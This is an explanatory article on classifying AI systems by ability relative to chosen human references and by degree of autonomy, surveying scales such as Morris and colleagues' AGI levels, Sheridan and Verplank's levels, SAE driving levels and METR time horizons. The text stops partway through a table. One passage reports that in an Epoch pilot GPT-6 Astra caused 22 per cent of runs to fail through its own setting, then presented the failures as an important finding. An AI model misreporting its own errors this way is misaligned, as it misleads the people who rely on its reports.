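# How to classify AI systems by human ability and autonomy

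## What is being classified, and why two questions are needed

Classifications of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually rest on two comparisons with people. The first is ability, or how well a system does a task compared with the people who normally do it. The second is independence, or how much of the task the system does without human involvement. Companies, regulators and researchers use these comparisons to call a system an assistant or a replacement, and to decide how much supervision it needs. People often confuse the two, for example by assuming that a system that acts alone must be about as good as a person.

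A hypothetical example shows why the two questions differ. A company has software that translates its documents, and it could use it in any of four ways.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What a translator does | Quality of the software's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Offers wording for a phrase | Writes the translation | Could be high or low |
| Drafting | Translates the whole text | Corrects the draft and releases it | Could be high or low |
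| Publishing at professional quality | Translates and publishes | Nothing | As good as the company's translators |
| Publishing at lower quality | Translates and publishes | Nothing | Worse than the company's translators, but usable |

The two publishing arrangements involve people equally little, but one produces better text. Drafting and publishing at professional quality might use the same program and produce the same sentences. The only difference would be whether a translator reads them before customers do. So we can't infer a system's ability with certainty from its independence, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this point about AI agents, meaning software that takes actions in an environment such as a web browser. It notes that a capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can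 work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

The distinction between ability and autonomy is older than modern AI and came from work on machine translation. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) surveyed the research groups then trying to build fully automatic translation as good as the work of an average qualified translator. He thought full automation was incompatible with that standard, so developers had to either accept lower quality or have a person edit the output, which strictly speaking made the machine an aid to translators. Where readers needed high quality, he favoured editing, because when a smooth text contains a few wrong sentences, readers can't easily tell which ones are wrong. He also believed he could all but prove that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never arrive. Whether or not he was right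 about that, quality and self-sufficiency are separate quantities, and a designer can give up some of either.

A third question is what happens to human work, which the answers to the first two do not settle. Suppose the company publishes machine translations of manuals that its translators used to handle. The software has taken over their work, even if its translations are worse. If the company instead publishes machine translations of customer reviews that nobody would have paid a translator to work on, the software has the same ability and autonomy but has not replaced any translator's work.

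### The terms

*Performance* is how well a system does a task, regardless of who starts or supervises it. Comparing it with human performance requires a *human reference*, which is a group of people together with their tools and working conditions. For translation, the reference could be a professional with a specialist dictionary and a full day, or a bilingual employee with ten minutes to spare. *Below human level* means worse than the chosen reference on the chosen measure, so the phrase is meaningful only when both are named. A translation system might be less accurate than the professional, more accurate than the employee, and faster than either.

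*Generality* is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats generality as the breadth of a system's capabilities and performance as their depth. A service that translates forty languages at professional quality is more general than one that translates only two at that quality, though it may be no better at those two.

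*Autonomy* is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. That involvement can range from typing each command to glancing at a log once a week, so most schemes grade autonomy in levels.

A system's *role* is whether its output supports a person's work or takes its place. An *assistive system* produces output that a person must still interpret or complete, as in the suggesting and drafting arrangements. Medical billing defines the term more narrowly. In *replacement*, the system does work a person would otherwise do, and no person redoes it. Many deployments mix the two through a *handoff*, in which the system handles some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. For example, the translation service might publish routine product descriptions itself and send contracts to a translator.

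Two more terms describe how well people and a system perform together. *Augmentation* means that people with the system perform better than people without it. *Synergy* means that they also perform better than the system alone. Suppose a company's translators produce 90 acceptable texts in every 100 when working alone, the software alone produces 80, and translators using the software produce 94. The company has both augmentation and synergy. If an update raises the software's score to 97 while the translators using it stay at 94, the company still has augmentation, because 94 is higher than 90, but it no longer has synergy. On this measure, it would get a higher share of acceptable texts by using the software alone.

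### Autonomy is not agency

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, though discussions of AI agents often use the two words as synonyms. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only some impetus for action and implies nothing about a mind. In practice, an agent's agency depends heavily on its tools. Their example is an agent that can only call a calculator. It may run continuously in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised, which gives it high autonomy, but its agency is low because it can do very little. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

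The distinction matters because the damage an unsupervised system can do depends on what it can access and change. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) apply the distinction to public administration, defining agency as what a system can perceive and affect. One of their examples is an agent that scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It has high autonomy but read-only access to outside sources, so a mistake in a briefing doesn't change the official record. Another is a tool that can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when an official triggers each step. They also distinguish whether a person must approve a filing, which is a matter of autonomy, from how hard the filing is to undo, which is a property of the action itself.

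Safin and Balta warn that the two dimensions may be defined separately, but they constrain each other in practice, because a system that runs with less human involvement also gets less human correction. The more autonomy it has, the more its powers need to stay within what it can do reliably by itself. Similarly, autonomy and performance are separate questions, but a sensible operator considers the answer to one before settling the other.

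Other papers divide these concepts differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy as one of four dimensions of agency, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that the term "agent" still has no standard definition, and lists autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness".

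A more troublesome difference is that *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) separates "automation", the share of a task that the machine performs, from "technical autonomy", the machine's freedom in how it performs that share, including whether it learns and adapts. By these definitions, a self-driving car that needs no human intervention is fully automated, but it may have little technical autonomy if the same information always leads to the same output. Feng and colleagues' definition would make that car highly autonomous, so their "autonomy" is closer to Simmler and Frischknecht's "automation". Anyone comparing levels across schemes therefore has to check the definitions first. The definition based on human involvement is more useful for deciding whether a system assists or replaces people, because even a perfectly rigid program can leave people with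 nothing to do.

### Two traditions behind the vocabulary

Words such as "assistant" and "augmentation" come from a tradition that treats computers as extensions of people. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which he admitted was a sample of one. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form.

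Licklider also described a less attractive arrangement, found in some large control systems, where automation had replaced most of the operators and those who remained mainly did what the engineers had been unable to automate. They were there, he wrote, "more to help than to be helped". He called such systems semi-automatic because they had been intended to be fully automatic but had fallen short. A person's presence in a system therefore does not show that the system is assisting that person.

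*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) treats a person and their tools as a single object of study. Engelbart defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In his example, an architect designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk redraws the site from any angle and calculates, for instance, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about it. On this view, measuring how well the architect and the clerk do together matters much more than measuring the clerk alone.

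The other tradition measures machines by whether they match people. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before, which makes human play the standard for the machine. Near the end of the paper, he hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

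Later definitions of human-level AI and of artificial general intelligence (AGI) still compared machines with people, but across a wider range of tasks. Morris and colleagues review nine such definitions. One describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and they object that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Another, from the charter of the AI company OpenAI, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines autonomy, performance and generality in one condition. A system that outperformed every professional but waited for approval at each step would arguably fail it for lack of autonomy, despite its ability.

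The traditions overlap. Licklider himself used a human reference when he noted that a program for proving geometry theorems worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors. He also conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most things. But the traditions disagree about what to aim for. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that AI which copies human abilities makes machines better substitutes for labour and weakens workers' bargaining power, whereas augmentation creates new capabilities and far more value. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies that the distinction between automation and augmentation is conceptually vague and has had too little empirical testing. It gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where it is unclear whether the machines augment the workers or the reverse.

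The charge of vagueness is fair when the labels apply to a whole technology or workplace, but weaker when they apply to a specific task. In a warehouse, one can ask who chooses the route, who picks up the item, and whether anyone repeats either step. The reply also raises the concern that the skills still left to the worker may become obsolete, which naming the task does not resolve.

### What exactly gets a label

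The classification therefore applies to a system doing a given task in a given deployment. "System" here includes the model, its tools and its interface. The deployment covers who uses the output, who checks it and what happens to it next.

A model's name is too coarse a unit to classify, because the same model performs better at some tasks than others and can be deployed with different degrees of autonomy. Morris and colleagues judged in September 2023 that the leading language models were competent at short essays and simple coding but much weaker at most other tasks. Feng and colleagues keep an agent's model, tools and environment the same and give it the same research question, about the economic impact of generative AI. They show how a developer could have the agent only offer help while the user works, or give it progressively more of the job. In medicine, Simmler and Frischknecht describe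 a diagnostic program that might suggest diagnoses to a physician, or choose one and order the medication without human influence.

Morris and colleagues leave deployment out of their definition of AGI. They argue that if a system can demonstrably do the tasks, legal or social obstacles to using it should not lower its rating. This is reasonable for tracking technical progress, but not for deciding whether a system is an assistant or a replacement, because a system that could replace a translator has not replaced anyone if it isn't being used.

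### Who needs the answer

Designers use these classifications to decide where a person should step in. Payers, such as hospitals or insurers, need to know whether they are buying a tool for a professional or a substitute for part of the professional's work. Regulators need to avoid treating unlike systems alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that, without gradations of autonomy, the same standard would burden agents that merely execute predefined workflows and leave gaps in the oversight of those that act independently. Lawyers and managers also care how work is divided between person and machine, because the division affects who answers for a mistake.

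Safety teams at AI developers use autonomy as a signal of risk. Feng and colleagues cite a policy from one developer, Anthropic, that associated even "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk. Autonomy also matters to ordinary users. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

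Once the system, task and deployment are fixed, the classification takes four steps:

1. Choose the human reference and measure the system's performance against it.
2. Measure how much of the task the system does without human involvement.
3. Decide whether the output supports a person's work or takes its place.
4. Check whether that role suits the system's ability, given what an error would cost and who would catch it.

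Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step, especially in the last row of the table, where the service publishes on its own and does useful work, but less well than a professional would.

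## Choosing the human comparison and measuring performance against it

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the phrase "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or under what conditions of access and effort. A tester has to settle these points before making the comparison, and must also decide what counts as doing the task well.

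### People, tools and tasks

An AI system should usually be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work. A company that would otherwise pay professional translators should compare the system with translators it could realistically hire. If its only alternative is a bilingual salesperson, it should compare the system with that person. Unskilled people are a poor reference for skilled work, since almost any translation program translates Finnish better than someone who doesn't speak it. They are a reasonable reference for tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as describing a photograph. Comparing a system with the best experts shows how much it could still improve, but seldom reflects what a buyer would otherwise get.

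The research group Epoch AI had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17 per cent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. At the hardest difficulty, then, the model is far below the best players, but these figures don't show how it compares with an ordinary player.

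Even after the comparison group is chosen, its score can be uncertain. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, on which experts with PhD-level training scored 65 per cent in 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 74 per cent after discounting mistakes that the experts themselves identified. A system that scored 70 per cent would be above the experts' first score but below their adjusted one.

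Morris and colleagues leave open whether testers should let people use tools, including AI, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. They give the example of a self-driving car, where a comparison with an unassisted driver would be less informative because most of the drivers it would replace already have some driver-assistance technology. By the same reasoning, a translator who normally works with a specialist dictionary and a database of past translations should have both during the test.

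The time limit matters as much as the tools, because a longer one can reverse the ranking of humans and AI. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, the best agents of the time scored roughly four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the same kind of experts working on the same kind of problems scored twice as high as the agents. Margondai and colleagues cite these results from a 2025 survey, and models have improved a great deal since.

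The test tasks should resemble the work the system will do. Morris and colleagues call this ecological validity, and they accept that it may mean giving up measures that are easy to automate. For example, a program may score a translation test made of news articles precisely, but the score is weak evidence of how well the system translates contracts.

### Average quality and serious errors

The last choice is which measure of performance to use. The same system can rank differently on average quality than on its rate of serious errors, and a buyer may care much more about one of them.

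OpenAI's GDPval test contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing which came from a model. Margondai and colleagues report that graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. That rate doesn't show how much worse the model's work was in the tasks it lost. The podcast Justified Posteriors reports that catastrophic errors, such as insulting a customer, recommending fraud or suggesting physical harm, caused 2.7 per cent of the AI's losses in the same test. If a model lost half of its comparisons, that would be about one task in every 75. The podcast's summary assumes, plausibly but without a measurement, that people make such errors much less often. It also notes that human graders agreed with each other only 70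 per cent of the time about which piece of work was better, so the rate of just under half is rough.

Suppose professional translators garble a safety warning in one manual out of 500, and the translation software does so in one out of 50. Over 5,000 manuals, the professionals would garble 10 warnings and the software 100, even if their average quality differed by only a few points. Conversely, software that writes stiff prose but never skips a line might score lower than professionals on average quality and still make fewer omissions.

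Measuring rare errors also takes a large sample. If one manual in 500 has a garbled warning, the chance that a sample of *n* manuals contains no such error is (499/500)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 1,500. So a tester who checks 500 manuals and finds nothing wrong hasn't shown that the software matches the professionals, although 500 manuals would be plenty for estimating average quality.

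### The performance levels of Morris and colleagues

The best-known scale for reporting the result comes from Morris and colleagues, who grade performance separately from autonomy. They define most performance levels by percentile, the share of adults with the relevant skill that the system matches or beats. For English writing, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English.

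| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system | General systems in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online services that pass small tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
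| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Spelling and grammar checkers | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The scale's second dimension separates narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most of these tasks, so a Competent system could be Expert at some of them. Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks or the proportion a system must pass, but they expect that proportion to be very high but short of 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. The last column of the table records their judgements in 2023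 and does not describe current models.

The revised paper renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which Morris and colleagues think describes the capability better. "Virtuoso" in older documents refers to the same level.

The scale does little to distinguish between systems below human level. Emerging is defined as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, but the next level, Competent, starts at the median skilled adult, so Emerging has to cover everything in between. In Finnish translation, a program that recognises a few dozen words would be in the same band as one that does better than 49 professionals in 100. Meanwhile, three levels cover the range from the 90th percentile upwards. This makes sense for a scale meant to track progress towards AGI, but it offers little help to someone deciding what a useful, imperfect system may do. Performance below the Competent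 threshold can still be useful, since half of all skilled adults fall below it by definition and many of them have jobs.

### One score against two groups

A hypothetical example shows how much a system's rating depends on which people it is compared with. A translation system scores 72 on a test. Professional translators average 75, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) of 5. Bilingual amateurs average 62, with a standard deviation of 8. Both groups' scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution.

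Subtracting the group's average from the system's score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the system's distance from the average in standard deviations. The system's percentile is the share of a normal distribution that lies below that point. Against the professionals, (72 − 75) / 5 = −0.6, which puts the system near the 27th percentile. Against the amateurs, (72 − 62) / 8 = 1.25, which puts it near the 89th percentile.

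| Score needed for | Against professionals | Against bilingual amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Competent (50th percentile) | 75.0 | 62.0 |
| Expert (90th percentile) | 81.4 | 72.3 |
| Exceptional (99th percentile) | 86.6 | 80.6 |

On Morris and colleagues' scale, the system is Emerging if "skilled adults" means professional translators. If it means everyone who speaks both languages, the system is Competent and about a quarter of a point short of Expert. In a pool of equal numbers of professionals and amateurs, it would be near the 58th percentile. Morris and colleagues' rule is to compare systems with people who have the relevant skill, but this doesn't determine which group to use, because bilingual amateurs can translate too.

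The system's percentile also depends on the spread of scores within the group. If the professionals' standard deviation were 2 instead of 5, the same three-point gap would put the system near their 7th percentile. A percentile doesn't show whether readers would notice a three-point difference.

### Diagnosis against generalist physicians

The same choices affect comparisons with real people. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nori and colleagues tested a Microsoft system that coordinates AI models to make diagnoses. The system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent.

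The system's lead of at least 60 percentage points was over generalist physicians, and the researchers did not let them use the search engines or colleagues they would usually consult. The cases were also unusually hard to diagnose and far from everyday practice.

The choice of generalists matters most on such cases, because in practice a generalist can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. To find out whether the system could replace a referral, a hospital would need to compare it with the relevant specialists, working as they normally do. For a clinic with no specialist within reach, the right comparison is a generalist with a search engine. The study doesn't show how much of the lead would remain against such a generalist, or on more ordinary cases.

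### What METR's time horizons measure

For software work, the most widely cited comparison with people uses time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes at a given rate of success. The length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

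1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It runs the AI agent on each task, normally six times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

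*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

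A headline figure of 27 hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, so someone who gives it such a task can't count on getting it back finished. The figure also doesn't measure how long the model works unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart in advance could rely on the model for about a third of the work. Otherwise, the user would have to check everything.

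Most employers want a success rate above 50 per cent. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*h*, where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. For an 80 per cent chance, *t* = 0.32*h*, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a horizon of just under nine hours at 80 per cent and about 23 minutes at 99 per cent. Margondai and colleagues, citing an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, put the 80 per cent horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon instead of a third. Any such calculation is approximate, as the GPT-5 results show, because that model's failures clustered on particular tasks. METR doesn't report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and broken tasks would affect the results too much.

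The human completion times need the same scrutiny. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, so METR recommends thinking of them as new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the project would often be quicker. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a different set of machine-learning tasks, notes that METR also let people use language models on the RE-Bench problems. People with AI help finish sooner, which makes each task count as shorter and lowers the model's horizon.

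METR's averages also leave out people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon might really be anywhere from about four hours to 23. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The choice of tasks has a similar effect on individual horizons. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how quickly models are improving than of how one model compares with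 a particular professional.

### The standard for Epoch AI's own staff

Epoch AI instead asked whether it would accept a model's work if an employee had submitted it. Mantell and Stewart report that in the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new hire. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

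Epoch graded the AI models' work on the points it would check in an employee's. The leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of those points on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. They also warn against reading the score as 65 per cent of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier points. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

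The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself.

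Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the same work met the contractor standard but not the employee standard. Epoch's employee standard is a pass mark rather than a percentile. It shows that the models' work was not ready to use, but not how many researchers elsewhere would have done worse. The 11 tasks come from one small research organisation and can't represent office work in general. The design does measure the quality of finished work well, which matters to anyone who hopes to use that work without a person correcting it.

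### Uneven ability

One objection to giving a model an overall level is that its ability varies between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch index for two leading models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Gaps between kinds of work can be much wider. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks.

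Morris and colleagues anticipated the problem and recommend that developers publish the mixture of levels a model reaches, which is more useful than a single label. Someone classifying one system on one task can also ignore its weaknesses elsewhere. But the problem remains within a task. Suppose two thirds of the translation system's test texts were product descriptions, on which it scored 78, and one third were contracts, on which it scored 60. The average is still 72. If professionals average 75 on both kinds of text, with a standard deviation of 5, the system is near their 73rd percentile on product descriptions but worse than more than 99 professionals in 100 on contracts. Its overall rank, near the 27th percentile, describes neither result, and a company that relied on it would be too cautious about using the system for product descriptions and far too willing to use it for contracts.

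Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results for each type of case, but they often won't know beforehand which types matter. A system may fail on texts with some feature, such as long tables, that nobody thought to record.

### Benchmark scores and deployed work

A second objection, supported by good evidence, is that benchmarks overstate what systems do in real use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch index. Six days later, Epoch announced that the model had missed its employee standard. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for such gaps: benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, many benchmarks compare models with earlier models instead of people, and developers sometimes train models towards the test. Memorisation may also contribute. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding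 that models tested on SWE-bench, which is made of real software faults, could locate the faulty file from a description of the fault far more often in the benchmark's own projects than in other projects.

METR gives similar warnings about its own results. Its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents' scores also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Users' skill can limit performance too. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people found it hard to write instructions that produced its best images.

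The size of the gap is less certain. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam finds the extrapolations 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious concern for anyone using the extrapolations to plan staffing. But the extrapolations use Epoch's index to predict METR's measure, so some of the discrepancy may come from that prediction and not from METR's tests.

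The gap also closes on particular tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

So a benchmark score can justify running a trial but can't replace it. In the translation example, the company could give a sample of its own recent texts to the software and to the translators who would otherwise handle them, with their usual tools and deadlines. Reviewers who don't know which translations came from the software could then score quality and count serious errors separately for each type of text. The company would need to repeat the trial when the software changes. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, so on tasks like METR's, last year's comparison may describe a much weaker system than the current one.

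## Measuring how much the system does without people

A trial at the translation company would show how good the software's texts are, but not how much of the work the software does alone, so autonomy needs its own scale. The main autonomy scales measure different things. Because a system can rate high on one and low on another, a level means little unless we know which scale it comes from.

### Who decides, and who is told

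Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance. Their ten levels divide decisions between the operator and the computer. Later writers usually give them in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose and act |
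| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accept it or choose another, and act |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Read the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it selects the matter for reporting | Read any report |
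| 10 | Acts without reporting | Nothing |

Papers define the top level, level 10, differently. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* (Lopes, Faria and Santos, 2024) describes it as acting without informing the user. *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as informing the person only if the computer decides to, but the table gives that description to level 9.

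The biggest practical step is from level 5 to level 6, because it changes what happens when nobody answers. If an editor is away, a level 5 system won't publish a translation, but a level 6 system will publish it when the time limit expires. At levels 7 to 10, the computer always acts on its own, and the levels differ only in what people learn afterwards, which affects whether anyone catches a mistake.

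The scale also doesn't account for who chose the task. A program that publishes a text unless someone objects within ten minutes is at level 6 whether an editor assigned the text or the program found it and decided it needed translating. Hasan and colleagues separate four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, splitting it into smaller tasks, starting new tasks, and changing how the participants work together. Their "delegated executor" has authority only to carry out a task, while their "proactive actor" may also split it up and start new tasks within its assigned work. They match the executor to levels 5 and 6 of the older scale and the proactive actor to levels 6 and 7, so a system at level 6 could be either.

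### Grading the stages of a task

A computer may do one part of a task alone and do nothing in another, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, graded automation separately at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Suppose the translation service collects new manuals from the company's files, translates them and flags sentences that may be wrong. An editor then chooses which translations to publish, and the service posts them. Automation is high for gathering, analysis and posting, but low for choosing what to publish. Averaging the four grades would hide the fact that matters most to the editor, that nothing is published until she chooses it.

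Lopes and colleagues found the same unevenness in a review of healthcare systems, which applied the ten levels to 43 studies published between 2006 and 2022. Autonomy was high mainly in components that made predictions, and lower in components that recommended what to do, where users kept responsibility for the decision. None of the systems made decisions with complete autonomy. Forecasting which patients will deteriorate belongs to the analysis stage, so a hospital can automate it fully and still leave every treatment decision to a doctor.

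The individual ratings in that review are less reliable than the overall pattern. A system qualified for a level by meeting any one of three conditions, and one of these, access to data about the situation, was the same for levels 2 to 10. Taken literally, the rule would let almost any system with data qualify for nine of the ten levels, so the reviewers must have relied heavily on judgement. They also rated published descriptions, which may differ from how clinicians used the systems.

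### Who has to take over

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the standard scale for driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale's six levels are based on who or what is responsible for the driving task and for what happens when the automation can't continue. The driving task covers steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road.

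| Level | Name | Who performs the driving task | Who takes over if the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, while the system either steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and responds | The driver |
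| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, under limited conditions | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, under limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, under all conditions a driver could manage | The system |

The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking notes that SAE's chart divides the levels into technologies that need human supervision and those that don't. The line falls between levels 2 and 3. A person in a level 3 car can stop watching the road, but she can't go to sleep, because she must still be ready to drive when the system prompts her to. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 among that year's main changes, along with new terms for people who support a vehicle remotely.

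Two of SAE's rules would be useful beyond cars. A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on one stretch of road and level 0 on the next. The level also depends on the role the designers intended each party to play. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on. She still has the role of driver even though she is neglecting it.

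The standard leaves out automatic emergency braking because the system intervenes only for a moment and the driver's role doesn't change. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same brakes would be at level 7 or above because they act without the driver's approval. Neither classification is wrong, since the scale grades a single decision and the standard grades responsibility for a continuing task.

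### Five roles for the user

AI agents do many kinds of work, so a scale for them can't be built around one task such as driving. Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role and list controls an agent must provide at each. The table applies the levels to their example of an agent working on a research question.

| Level and user's role | What happens in the research task | Controls the agent must provide |
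|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | User-managed planning; the agent acts only when invoked or approved |
| 2: Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide the work; the user can edit or take over the agent's part | Transfer of control in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3: Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user about priorities and sources | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval |
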